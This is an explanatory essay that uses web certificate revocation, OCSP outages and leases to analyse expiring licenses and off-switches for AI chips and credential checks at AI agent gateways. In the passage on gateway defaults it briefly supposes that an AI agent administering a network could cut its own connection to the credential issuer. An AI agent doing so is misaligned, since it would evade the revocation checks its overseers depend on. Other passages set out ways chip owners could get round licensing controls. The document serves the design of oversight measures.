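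Few websites took the risk of using Must-Staple. Of about 113 million valid certificates that Chung and colleagues examined in April 2018, only 29,709 used it, and only 100 of those belonged to the million most popular sites. Except for Firefox on desktop computers and Android phones, the browsers the team tested accepted a Must-Staple certificate that arrived without a status answer, and didn't query the CA themselves. A developer of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, said in a discussion titled *Feature request* that Must-Staple was not on the roadmap because user data suggested it was "not quite ready for prime time". Website operators had little to gain while most browsers ignored the instruction, and browser makers could point to the unreliable servers as a reason to wait.

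Must-Staple never got past this stage. Let's Encrypt, which had issued 97% of the Must-Staple certificates in the 2018 sample, decided to close its OCSP service and had to end Must-Staple first. According to the schedule that Helme reproduces, it planned to refuse Must-Staple requests from new users on January 30, 2025. Let's Encrypt's *Removing OCSP URLs from Certificates* announced that all such requests would fail from May 7. The hosting company WordPress VIP (2025) stopped stapling that year, after checking that no active customer had a Must-Staple certificate. Browsers that enforced the instruction would have rejected such a certificate once stapling stopped.

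If Must-Staple had been popular, this retirement would have been much harder. A certificate that requires fresh proof stops working when nobody supplies it, even if the holder has done nothing wrong. Similarly, a licensing authority for AI chips could lose its funding or legal mandate while chips already in data centers still require its signature. The designers of a hard-fail scheme would need to decide before manufacture who could take over the authority's role, or how the requirement could end.

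Langley saw Must-Staple as one of two likely solutions. The other was to issue certificates that last only a few days, so that a CA could revoke one by declining to renew it. He noted that the two have the same effect. A certificate that is valid for years but useless without a proof from the past few days effectively lasts only a few days. The web eventually moved toward short-lived certificates, which need fewer parts to work.

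### When a slow server is worse than a dead one

Apple used OCSP for the purpose Langley considered suitable. When someone opens an application on a Mac, macOS may check online whether Apple has revoked the developer's signing certificate. Earlier versions of macOS seem to have relied on a local list that Apple updated every couple of weeks, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020). With online checks, Apple could block a malicious program within minutes.

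On November 12, 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, Apple's OCSP service faltered. Applications stopped opening on Macs around the world, and many users could not work for several hours. This happened even though Apple had chosen soft-fail, which meant that a Mac with no internet connection, or on a network that blocked Apple's server, opened applications without checking them.

The software kept waiting because the Mac could still connect to Apple's server but didn't get a usable answer. As Daring Fireball (2020) explained, the designers had planned for a missing network but apparently not for a server that accepted connections and then failed to respond. *What Happened to My Mac?*, from the security company SentinelOne, advised users to disconnect from the internet if the problem happened again, open their applications and then reconnect.

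Soft-fail needs a deadline because software can detect a refused connection immediately, but can only detect a very slow server by timing out. The same problem would arise in a training cluster where thousands of chips must stay synchronized. If each chip paused for an unanswered status check, the cluster could stop even though its designers had chosen to let it continue. It would be better for the chips to send the query in the background while their current authorization is still valid, and to act only when that authorization runs out.

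Apple promised that within a year it would add "strong protections against server failure" and a setting to let users opt out of the checks. A year later, The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) found no sign of further outages, but also no opt-out setting. Apple's current support page, *Safely open apps on your Mac*, still describes online certificate checks and doesn't mention an opt-out.

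### Why a chip's owner can ignore a stop order

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that enforce rules and considers how an owner could block messages. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could read the data going in and out and block operations that broke the rules. For example, it could require a current license from an outside authority before allowing a very large training run.

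Petrie and colleagues reject canceling a license by sending the chip an order to stop, because the owner "ultimately controls what information reaches" the device. The enclosure might protect the second processor from physical attack, but the owner can still filter out the order at the edge of the data center. They conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a license that expires. The authority stops the chip by not renewing the license, so the owner has no message to block.

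Langley's argument also applies here, with the chip's owner in place of the thief. The thief had to get between a visitor and the CA, and could usually stay there only for a while, but the owner is always between the chip and the authority. Pushed lists therefore lose their advantage. The operator of a fake hotspot would struggle to block Chrome's updates for weeks, but a company can easily keep its own data center disconnected for the length of a training run.

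The default also changes owners' incentives. An owner who expected a revocation would have a reason to cut the connection if chips kept running without an answer, but not if they stopped without a renewal (hard-fail). Under hard-fail, most missing answers would therefore come from broken networks or failures at the authority, and false stops would mostly hurt legitimate developers. Hard-fail is still the right default for these chips, but each license has to last long enough to cover an ordinary outage.

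The conclusion applies only if the chip's owner cannot bypass the license requirement. An owner who can reset the chip's clock, extract its secrets or replace its internal software may be able to keep an expired license alive. Expiry removes the need to deliver a stop order, but the chip must still resist tampering.

A chip without a license need not shut down completely. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline ruleset, a set of uses that remain permitted after the license expires. It might allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or allow the chip to run particular models that an authority had approved as safe. A company could then keep serving customers with an approved model during an outage while its training run was paused. This would limit both the damage from a false stop and the power of whoever issues the licenses.

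The baseline has its own risks. Forcing owners to install a new version would be difficult, so a loophole might stay open indefinitely. An authority might also approve a model and discover years later that people could use it to do serious harm. Petrie and colleagues point out that such approvals would be irrevocable, which would defeat part of the purpose of a scheme built to make permissions revocable.

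### When a cloud provider controls the switch

A customer who rents chips from a cloud provider usually cannot block a stop order, because the order travels through the provider's own equipment. The provider runs the network and the scheduling system and can cut power to the machines, while the customer controls only the software inside them. Petrie and colleagues' argument about blocked signals depends on the owner also being the restrained party, but here they are different companies.

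A direct stop order can therefore work in the cloud. The provider can let a permitted job continue until the authority orders it to stop, so a weekend failure of the authority's servers wouldn't interrupt any jobs. This is soft-fail, but it's much safer than the browser's version because the customer can't keep the order from reaching the provider.

The authority would still have to reach the provider, and a provider might not want to lose a large customer. But the provider would find it hard to claim for long that it had never received the order. An authority that deals with only a few cloud companies can demand a signed acknowledgment within, say, an hour, and can telephone or send someone to the office if none arrives. People would then find out why the provider hadn't answered, so software wouldn't have to guess. A provider that acknowledged the order but kept the job running would be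 disobeying it, which is a matter for law and inspection.

The advantage disappears when a company trains its own model in its own cloud. The company is then both the provider and the permission holder, and it controls every connection to the chips. It is in the same position as any other chip owner, so an authority that didn't trust it would need expiring licenses or some independent control inside the data center.

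A competitor or hostile state could also try to halt an expensive training run by forging a stop order, so the provider would have to verify the authority's signature before acting. With expiring licenses, an attacker can stop a run by keeping the renewal from arriving.

### What Nvidia's GPUs do today

No AI chip is known to enforce a revocable license for training runs, but Nvidia already checks revocation for its data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). The check is part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company that operates the machine. Before trusting a GPU, the customer can request an attestation report, which is a signed description of the GPU's internal software and settings. A certificate shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device, and a program called a verifier compares the description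 with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

The verifier does check certificate status. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the results include an OCSP status of good, revoked or unknown for the GPU's certificates and for those that protect the reference values. They also show whether the answer contains the random number that the verifier put in its query. This prevents an attacker from replaying an old "good" answer, an attack Langley described for websites. The results can also include a warning that Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, a temporary state that the web's rules forbid.

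Nvidia's *Releases* dates the OCSP service to July 2023, when it covered the H100 GPU. A sample answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for exactly one day.

If the verifier can't reach a service it needs, it retries. If the problem persists, it abandons the verification and returns an error, according to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. Customers can also send the attestation report to a remote service for verification. The guide's Python edition lists separate error codes for a failed OCSP query, a revoked certificate and an unknown certificate. With each of these errors, the remote service returns an empty result, which can't be used as evidence that the GPU is trustworthy. Nvidia's attestation is therefore hard-fail, although the separate codes would let an operator retry after an outage and permanently exclude a revoked device.

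This makes Nvidia's servers a possible single point of failure. Running the verifier locally doesn't remove the dependence. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local verifier still uses the company's cloud service for OCSP. Intel, which offers its own verification service, notes the same limitation when customers use that service with a local Nvidia verifier. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores OCSP data on site for data centers with no outside connection. Like a stapled answer, the stored data can keep the system working during an outage until they expire.

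A failed attestation doesn't by itself stop the GPU from working. In confidential-computing mode, a GPU can't accept work until it is set to "ready". Nvidia leaves this step to the user or the software that manages the machines, and a successful attestation doesn't trigger it automatically. On Google Cloud, the customer types a one-line command after each reboot. The command doesn't include an attestation result, so a customer could apparently run it without checking anything. Outside confidential-computing mode, the step isn't required.

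This design makes sense for customers who want to know whether a GPU is safe, since skipping the check would mainly put their own data at risk. But a company whose training license had been withdrawn would have every reason to skip it. The existing system supplies the status check and the hard-fail response, but the machine's operator still decides whether to refuse to run the GPU. To turn attestation into a license check, the chip would have to refuse the "ready" command without a valid authorization, or someone else would have to withhold something the GPU needed. For example, the owner of an encrypted model could release the key only to GPUs that had passed attestation.

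### Choosing a default for each enforcement point

One way to choose is to compare the expected harm of each option. Let *p* be the probability that the authorization has been revoked when a check gets no answer, *F* the harm from stopping a legitimate holder, and *M* the harm from letting a revoked one continue. Hard-fail does less expected harm when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

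A large training run has a high *F*. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips wastes $200,000 for every idle hour, so a false stop of 12 hours costs $2.4 million. If the authority puts the harm from an unauthorized run at $1 billion, hard-fail is cheaper when more than about one in 400 unanswered checks hides a revocation. Estimates of that harm would be highly disputable, and a much lower figure would raise the threshold. But under soft-fail, an owner who can block messages at will, and gains from doing so, could push *p* well above the threshold.

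Soft-fail would catch many revoked credentials at an agent's gateway, because someone using stolen credentials from outside usually can't interrupt the connection between the gateway and the issuer, much as the criminal who emails malware can't block Apple's server. But an attacker might still overload the issuer, and an agent that administers the company's network might be able to cut the connection itself. The gateway's default should therefore depend on the action. It could accept the last known status for a few minutes when an agent tries to read a routine document, but require a current answer before the agent sends money or deletes a database.

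| Enforcement point | Who can block the message | What a false stop costs | Default when no answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | An attacker near the visitor | One web page, or thousands of sites if a CA's server fails | Soft-fail for live queries, with pushed lists or short-lived certificates for protection |
| Chip in its owner's data center (proposal) | The owner, who is also the party under restraint | An idle cluster, at about $200,000 an hour in the example above | Hard-fail when the current license expires, possibly with a baseline of permitted uses |
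| Cloud provider renting chips to a customer | The provider, but not the customer | The customer's idle job and the provider's lost revenue | Continue until a signed stop order arrives; the authority pursues any missing acknowledgment |
| Cloud provider training its own model | The provider, who is also the party under restraint | An idle cluster | Hard-fail, as for any other chip owner |
| Agent gateway, routine action | Rarely the agent; sometimes an attacker who overloads the issuer | A failed task that the agent can usually repeat | Accept the last known status for a short time |
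| Agent gateway, action that is hard to undo | The same parties as for a routine action | A delayed payment or system change | Hard-fail |

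## Choosing how long an authorization lasts

An expiring license lets an authority stop an AI chip without sending a message that the chip's owner could block, but the authority must choose how long each license lasts. Long licenses weaken revocation because a revoked holder can keep working until the current license expires, while short ones make legitimate holders more likely to lose authorization when the authority's servers fail. Engineers first faced this choice in shared file systems in the 1980s and later on the web, and much of it is simple arithmetic.

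### Leases between computers

A lease is an authorization that expires unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) applied the idea to workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. These copies became outdated when someone changed the file on the server. A workstation could avoid using an outdated copy by asking the server before every use, or the server could promise to announce every change. The Andrew file system had tried both. Its prototype asked every time, which overloaded the server as the system grew. A later version relied on announcements, but a workstation that lost contact could keep using an outdated copy, so workstations checked with the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. Browsers later faced nearly the same choice between OCSP queries and pushed lists.

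A lease bars the server from changing the file for a set time, such as ten seconds, without the workstation's approval. During that time the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server. To change the file sooner, the server must request approval from every leaseholder. If one doesn't respond, the server waits for that lease to expire. Expiry therefore covers cases where a message doesn't get through, and an AI authority could combine messages and expiry in the same way.

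Short leases save almost as much traffic as long ones. Suppose *N* workstations each read a file *r* times a second under leases of *t* seconds. Obtaining a lease takes a request and a reply, and each lease covers the read that prompted it and about *rt* later ones, so the server handles about 2*Nr*/(1 + *rt*) messages a second. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on a research system called V. At that rate, a ten-second lease cuts this traffic to about a tenth of what it would be if the workstations checked with the server on every read. They estimated that the server's total traffic would fall by 27%, to within 4.5% of the level with leases that never expired. The measurements came from a single workstation recompiling a program, but the way traffic falls as leases get longer doesn't depend much on the details.

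Gray and Cheriton proposed that the server regularly broadcast an extension of all the leases on standard programs, which everyone used and hardly anyone changed. To update a program, the server would leave it out of the next broadcast and wait for the old lease to expire. An authority that revokes a chip's license by not renewing it would be using the same method.

Leases depend on clocks. A workstation with a slow clock keeps using a lease after the server considers it expired, while a fast clock only causes extra renewals. Gray and Cheriton shortened each lease slightly to allow for clock errors and treated large errors as rare accidents. But the owner of a licensed chip could slow its clock deliberately.

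A server that crashes and loses its records must also wait for the longest lease it ever granted to expire before it can safely change anything. Similarly, an AI authority that lost its records couldn't be sure a particular company had no valid license until the longest possible license had run out.

### The case against revocation lists

In 1998 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest proposed replacing CRLs with recently issued certificates. *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* gives the example of an electronic badge checker at the door of a sensitive room. It may require evidence no more than a day old that a visitor still works for the company, and a weekly CRL can't provide that. Rivest argued that whoever accepts a certificate should decide how recent the evidence must be, because they bear the risk of a mistake. He also argued that the certificate's holder should obtain that evidence,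 and that the simplest kind is a new certificate.

Rivest also wanted issuers to guarantee certificates for a fixed period. An ordinary certificate is good until it expires unless the issuer revokes it, so a careful person has to check for revocation every time. Under Rivest's proposal, the issuer would guarantee the certificate until one date and expect it to remain good until a second, after which nobody should accept it. Between the two dates, people could accept it for low-risk purposes or ask the holder for a newer one.

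The proposal would handle stolen keys separately. The owner of a stolen key would use it to sign a "suicide note" declaring the key no longer valid. A network of bureaus would collect these notes and issue "certificates of health" for keys with no reported problem. But a certificate of health can also go out of date, so this part of the proposal mostly moved the problem to another organization.

In *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) studied three settings and found that CRLs were the most efficient method in some of them. They also disputed Rivest's view of who bears the risk, arguing that a shopper who sends a credit card number to an impostor has limited liability, while the real merchant may lose its reputation.

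In *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, Li and Feigenbaum replied that the shopper, or the shopper's insurer, still has the most to lose from any single fraud. Merchants and CAs can recommend a recency standard, but only the person accepting the certificate can apply it at the moment of decision. Li and Feigenbaum agreed with McDaniel and Rubin that no method suits every setting. Revocation lists, for example, work well when a few checkers with fast connections handle requests from many certificate holders.

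An AI agent's gateway often fits that description. Its owner suffers if it accepts a revoked credential, so Rivest's rule works well there and the owner can decide how recent a credential must be. The rule fails for a licensed chip, because the chip's owner may benefit if it accepts an old license, while the public bears the risk. Rivest's reasoning implies that the authority should set the license's lifetime and that the owner must not be able to extend it.

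*Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) describes a working prototype of the idea for the web. A website would sign up with a CA for a year, but each certificate would last only four days. A program on the website's server would fetch a new one every day until the CA refused to supply any more. If a fetch failed, the site would have a few days to fix the problem. The team chose four days because software kept OCSP answers for about that long on average, so a thief would have no more time to use a stolen key than under OCSP.

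All the major browsers already warned users about expired certificates, so they needed no changes. This mattered especially for phones, whose makers could take many months to distribute an update. Users could click through the warning, so the team recommended blocking the connection outright.

The CA could sign each certificate on request, which meant keeping its signing key on a computer connected to the internet. Or it could sign a batch in advance, keep the key offline and revoke by deleting the certificates it hadn't yet handed out. Outside companies could distribute the batch, so renewals would continue even if an attacker overwhelmed the CA with traffic. Someone who broke in could steal certificates for many days ahead, but couldn't use them without the website's private key. An AI authority could stockpile signed licenses in the same way. But a chip's owner already has the chip, so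 an owner whose license the authority had revoked could use leaked licenses immediately.

### How short web certificates are becoming

The industry's first rulebook allowed certificates to last 60 months, a limit later reduced to 39. The CA/Browser Forum cut the limit to 825 days in March 2018 and then to 398. In April 2025 its members voted for the current schedule, as CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records. Of the 30 CAs that took part, 25 voted in favor and five abstained, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and, according to the CA DigiCert, will fall to 100 days on March 15, 2027, and to 47 days two years later.

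The ballot's main argument was that a certificate states what was true on the day the CA issued it, and becomes less reliable with time. Domains change hands, for example, and former contractors may keep copies of keys. Revocation works only if someone reports the problem, the CA revokes the certificate and the browser receives that information. By contrast, the CA/Browser Forum called browsers' enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

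The same ballot will reduce how long a CA can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain, from 398 days to 10. Without this change, a CA could keep renewing certificates based on a year-old check. An AI authority could make the same mistake. If its servers renewed every license automatically without anyone looking at new inspection reports, daily renewal would provide very little oversight.

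Certificates that last seven days or less don't need revocation. The CA/Browser Forum first set this limit at ten days, and it fell to seven in March 2026. Ristić expects that most sites will eventually use 47-day certificates and that those wanting more security will use seven-day ones. The second group would lose little by giving up revocation, because OCSP responses typically stayed valid for about a week anyway.

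Let's Encrypt has offered six-day certificates to everyone since January 2026. They last 160 hours, according to McPherrin's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (2026). Website operators have to ask for them, and Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default because many operators haven't fully automated renewal. As of July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Operators have been able to choose 45-day certificates since May 2026. The default is scheduled to fall to 64 days on February 10, 2027 and to 45 days on February 16, 2028, according to Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

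The network researcher Geoff Huston doubts that this will help much. Huston (2026), in *Revocation*, points out that attackers now do their damage in minutes or hours, so a thief would hardly notice whether a stolen key worked for 90 days or 45. Even seven days seems too long to him. He would prefer to publish keys through the internet's domain name system, where stored copies typically expire within hours or days. (He also wrote that nobody, to his knowledge, had issued certificates lasting only a few days, although Let's Encrypt had been doing so for months.)

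Huston is right about fast attacks. Expiry does nothing in the first hour after a theft, but it can end misuse that would otherwise continue for weeks. For AI, its usefulness depends on how quickly the harm occurs. An agent with stolen credentials can empty an account in minutes, so a lease of several days would be nearly useless. But a frontier training run takes weeks, so a license that expired within a few days could still prevent most of it.

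### What an hour of outage tolerance costs

Suppose each authorization lasts for a time *L* and the holder renews it every *R*, where *R* is shorter than *L*. Each renewal provides a new authorization that lasts for the full *L*.

Residual authority is how long an authorization stays valid after the authority decides to revoke it. If the authority decides immediately after a renewal, the full *L* remains. If it decides just before the next renewal, *R* has already passed and *L* − *R* remains. When the decision is equally likely to come at any point between renewals, the average is *L* − *R*/2.

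Outage tolerance is the longest issuer outage that a legitimate holder is sure to survive without interruption. In the worst case, the issuer fails just as the holder tries to renew. The current authorization then has *L* − *R* left, which is both the outage tolerance and the minimum residual authority.

If expiry is the only control, every hour of outage that a legitimate holder is sure to survive is also an hour that a revoked holder can use, because in both cases the enforcement point receives no renewal. Cryptography can't remove this trade-off, because it can prove who sent a message but not why a message failed to arrive.

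The table applies the formulas to five cases. Certbot, the EFF's program for managing certificates, renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days.

| Authorization | Lifetime *L* | Renewal every *R* | Outage tolerance | Residual authority | Average residual authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day certificate | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days | 30 to 90 days | 60 days |
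| 45-day certificate | 45 days | 30 days | 15 days | 15 to 45 days | 30 days |
| Six-day certificate | 160 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours | 80 to 160 hours | 120 hours |
| Certificate proposed by Topalovic and colleagues | 96 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 72 to 96 hours | 84 hours |
| Hypothetical seven-day AI license | 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 6 to 7 days | 6.5 days |

The six-day certificate and the 2012 proposal have similar outage tolerance, but average residual authority is 36 hours shorter in the 2012 proposal because the holder renews every day. In general, if the holder renews every *R*, a designer who wants an outage tolerance of *T* must accept an average residual authority of *T* + *R*/2. Renewing more often reduces *R*/2, with diminishing returns. With six days of tolerance, switching from daily to hourly renewal would shorten average residual authority by only 11.5 hours, and no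 renewal schedule could bring residual authority below six days.

The average is too optimistic for a holder who sees the revocation coming. A company that expects to lose its license after a failed inspection can renew just before the revocation and keep its authorization for the full *L*. An authority could prevent this by issuing renewals only at fixed times, but it should still plan for the maximum.

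The right amount of tolerance depends on how much harm false stops and unauthorized work do. Suppose an authority has 20 license holders and revokes one license a year, and another day of tolerance would prevent one outage every 20 years that would otherwise stop all 20 holders. On average, the extra day would prevent one false stop a year and give one revoked holder a year another day of work. The extra day is worthwhile if a false stop does more harm than a day of unauthorized work. Improving the authority's servers would prevent false stops without helping revoked holders, so it is the better choice unless it is very expensive.

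### The load on the issuer

If *N* holders each renew every *R*, the issuer handles *N*/*R* renewals per unit of time. Let's Encrypt issues ten million certificates a day, which implies roughly 600 million holders if most renew every 60 days, counting each certificate that somebody keeps renewing as one holder. If they all switched to 45-day certificates and renewed every 30 days, the load would double to 20 million renewals a day. With six-day certificates renewed every 80 hours, the load would be 180 million a day, or about 2,100 a second.

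That is still about 1.5% of the 140,000 OCSP queries a second that Aas reported. The number of renewals depends on the number of certificates, whereas the number of queries grew with the number of people browsing. A renewal takes more work than a query, though, because the CA has to make a new signature, enter the certificate in public logs and often recheck control of the domain.

Server load would hardly limit how often chip licenses could be renewed, since 100,000 chips renewing daily would make little more than one request a second. Load matters more for agents, because a million agents each renewing a token every five minutes would make about 3,300 requests a second.

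### When nobody renews

The formulas assume that holders renew on time, but holders sometimes forget. On December 6, 2018, a certificate in network software made by Ericsson expired. Up to 32 million people in Britain who used O2's network lost mobile data for most of a day. SoftBank in Japan used Ericsson's software too, and about 30 million of its subscribers lost service for more than four hours.

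On May 4, 2019, a certificate that Mozilla used to authenticate Firefox add-ons expired. Firefox rechecked add-ons about once a day, so over the following hours it disabled nearly all of them for millions of users. Tor Browser, an anonymity tool based on Firefox, lost the NoScript add-on, which some users relied on to block hostile code. Mozilla began distributing a replacement certificate within about half a day, through a channel it normally used for experiments. Users who had turned off that channel had to wait for a new version of Firefox.

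In both cases, people had overlooked a renewal, which is easy to do with a task that comes up once in several years. No issuer had broken down or decided to revoke anything. Outage tolerance doesn't help if nobody tries to renew. More frequent renewal makes the mistake less likely because it forces people to automate the task, and a fault in the automation shows up while there is still time to fix it. The damage was widespread because so much depended on a single certificate. One-week licenses for each chip wouldn't protect a data center if the authority signed them all with a key whose own certificate expired unnoticed.

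Automation can also fail when the lifetime changes. Let's Encrypt warns that some software renews every 60 days regardless of how long the certificate lasts. When the default lifetime falls to 64 days in 2027, a site with such software will have only four days to fix a failed renewal before its certificate expires. With 45-day certificates, it will be without a valid certificate for 15 days out of every 60. Let's Encrypt recommends that software ask the CA when to renew, and that operators set alerts for late renewals.

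### Ways to survive a longer outage

The seven-day license renewed daily, with six days of outage tolerance, makes a useful test case for the possible remedies.

Early renewal is the easiest option. If the holder renewed every 12 hours instead of every 24, outage tolerance and minimum residual authority would both rise from six days to 6.5. Average residual authority would rise from 6.5 days to 6.75, and the maximum would stay at seven. If the issuing authority also shortened the license to 6.5 days, outage tolerance would stay at six days and average residual authority would fall to 6.25.

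An issuer can also ask holders to renew ahead of schedule. On May 8, 2026, Let's Encrypt briefly stopped issuing certificates after discovering that some of the certificates linking its new roots to its old ones lacked a required field. According to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), it then used its renewal service to tell affected sites to renew immediately. An AI authority could likewise ask holders to renew before planned maintenance. Each holder would then start the maintenance with a full seven days of authorization, but a holder whose license the authority revoked during the maintenance could also remain authorized for up to seven days.

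Using several issuers can reduce the need for licenses that tolerate long outages. If two issuers are each unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be unavailable only 0.01% of the time. The authority might then accept a two-day license renewed daily, which would cut average residual authority to 1.5 days. The second issuer adds no residual authority if both learn of a revocation at once. If one learns a day late, the holder can get a last seven-day license from it just before it does, and so stay authorized for up to eight days after the revocation. An issuer that refuses to apply the revocation could keep renewing the holder's license indefinitely. Requiring signatures from any two of three issuers would tolerate one failed or uncooperative issuer, though the chips would need all three public keys before the outage.

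Staggered expiry means spreading out renewals so that licenses don't all expire together. Let *L* be how long a license lasts and *R* the time between renewals. Once an outage has lasted for a time *t*, between *L* − *R* and *L*, the share of holders whose authorization has expired is (*t* − (*L* − *R*))/*R*. With 90-day certificates renewed at day 60, no holder would lose service in the first 30 days of an outage, and a quarter would have lost it by day 45. With the seven-day license, everyone would lose service during the seventh day, because daily renewal spreads the expiries over only one day.

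If expiry dates are staggered, the first failures in an outage alert everybody else, and the issuer doesn't face all the renewal requests at once when it recovers. Staggering doesn't change any single holder's outage tolerance or average residual authority. But it can add residual authority if a company holds a separate license for each chip, since the company could move its work to the chips whose licenses expire last.

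A grace period lets the holder continue for a time *G* after expiry. If nothing else changes, this is the same as a lifetime of *L* + *G*. Three days of grace would raise the seven-day license's outage tolerance from six days to nine, and its average residual authority from 6.5 days to 9.5. The authority can't reserve the grace period for outages, because the chip can't distinguish an outage from a refusal to renew.

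Grace periods are more useful when they allow less than the full license does. Rivest's middle phase, in which a certificate was good enough for low-risk purposes, worked this way. If a chip ran at a tenth of its normal speed during a three-day grace period, a revoked holder would gain only 0.3 days of full-speed computing. A legitimate training run would slow greatly but could keep its progress, and services that needed little computing might continue almost normally.

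Gray and Cheriton's original design offers another option when the authority can usually deliver a message. If a cloud provider normally obeys a stop order within an hour, residual authority normally lasts at most an hour, even under a monthly license. The license's length matters only if the order fails to arrive or the provider ignores it. A chip owner who can block the order can always keep using the chips until the license expires, so the same authority might reasonably issue monthly licenses to cloud customers and much shorter ones to companies that own their chips.

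## Licensing a frontier training run so that it can be stopped

Researchers have proposed ways an AI chip could enforce an expiring license, in enough detail to estimate what a revocation would stop and what it would cost. The closest things in commercial use are Nvidia's leases for shared graphics chips, which serve a different purpose, and cloud providers' power to suspend customers.

### A license in a small file

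*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest design. It needs only new firmware, the basic software built into a chip, so a manufacturer could add it to chips it has already sold. A regulator signs each license, a small file containing the ID number of one chip, an ID number for the license, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 6.8 days at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second.

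The chip enforces the license as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the version isn't older than the permitted minimum.
2. It looks in its memory for a license. The chip ID must match its own, the license ID must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be reasonable, and the regulator's signature must be valid.
3. If it finds no such license, it requests one and does no computation until it gets it.
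4. If it finds one, it permanently records the license ID and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The chip ID prevents owners from using one license on thousands of chips, and the record of used licenses prevents them from loading the same file repeatedly. The version check relies on a counter that can only go up, so owners can't return to firmware that predates the licensing. But if the manufacturer signs a version with a serious flaw, owners who stay on that version can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

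The record of used licenses could limit how short the licenses can be. Petrie suggests keeping it in the same kind of one-way memory as the version counter, where an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each license used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life could accept only 100 licenses, so they would have to last more than 18 days on average. Restarts make this worse, because the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off and needs another license when it restarts. Alternatively, Petrie suggests, the chip could send the regulator a request containing a random number each time it starts. This needs no permanent record, but the regulator must answer before the chip can work.

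Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and inferred from public documents that Nvidia's H100 had the necessary security features. More than two years later, no AI chip is known to use the design. The design would be vulnerable to physical attacks, although Petrie expected these to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

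### Thousands of switches in one chip

Under the firmware design, an attacker who defeats one mechanism unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into the chip's circuits. Each block controls a simple function that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging those functions. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, even by a secret project with a billion dollars to spend.

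Every block needs its own license. The block generates a nonce, a random number it will almost certainly never repeat, and the chip sends the nonce to the authority, probably through the owner's network. The authority signs a license valid only for that nonce. After checking the signature, the block adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, and a block with no allowance stops working.

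The nonces prevent owners from storing licenses for later. Under the firmware design, owners could build up a stockpile, so Petrie suggested that regulators demand proof that a chip had used its old licenses before issuing more. But stored licenses also have a legitimate use, because large clusters often have to restart chips after faults, and a restarted chip has no allowance. It can load a spare license under the firmware design, but under the embedded design it has to reach the authority, and it stays off if the authority's servers are down. A seven-day license renewed daily therefore protects a chip from a six-day outage only if the chip keeps running. Since the chips in a training run depend on one another, a few restarts during an outage could halt the run unless the owner had spare chips already powered on and licensed.

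A large cluster would also need a very large number of licenses. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses a day for each block. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then need 200 million licenses a day, or about 2,300 a second. That is 20 times the number of certificates Let's Encrypt issues on a busy day, although the licenses wouldn't require a CA's domain name checks. Delivery would also have to be extremely reliable. If one block in ten million failed to get its license, ten blocks would fail across the cluster, probably in ten different chips.

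Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and that operators of isolated data centers may object to sending out the nonces, because outgoing data can carry hidden secrets.

### Verification keys that nobody can replace

When a signature method becomes unsafe, a browser maker can drop it in an update. In the embedded design, the public key that verifies licenses is part of the circuit, and the main type of block holds no secret for an attacker to extract. But the designer must choose the key and the signature method before manufacture, and both must stay secure until owners retire the chips, which takes ten years if a chip is developed for three years, sold for two and run for five.

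The authority could lose control of its private key during that time. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate in using the keys, and giving each batch of chips a different key so that one theft would unlock only one batch. Separate keys wouldn't help if somebody broke the signature method itself, because the attacker could then calculate every batch's private key and unlock all the chips, whereas a physical attack has to be repeated on each chip. The main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break.

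Petrie's remedy is to put blocks with different signature methods in the same chip, including quantum-resistant ones, which researchers were still reviewing in 2025. Other blocks would share a secret key with the authority. Some would use no cryptography. They would hold a long string of secret bits, and the authority would reveal a few of them in each license. Someone who broke one method would still have to get past the blocks that used the others.

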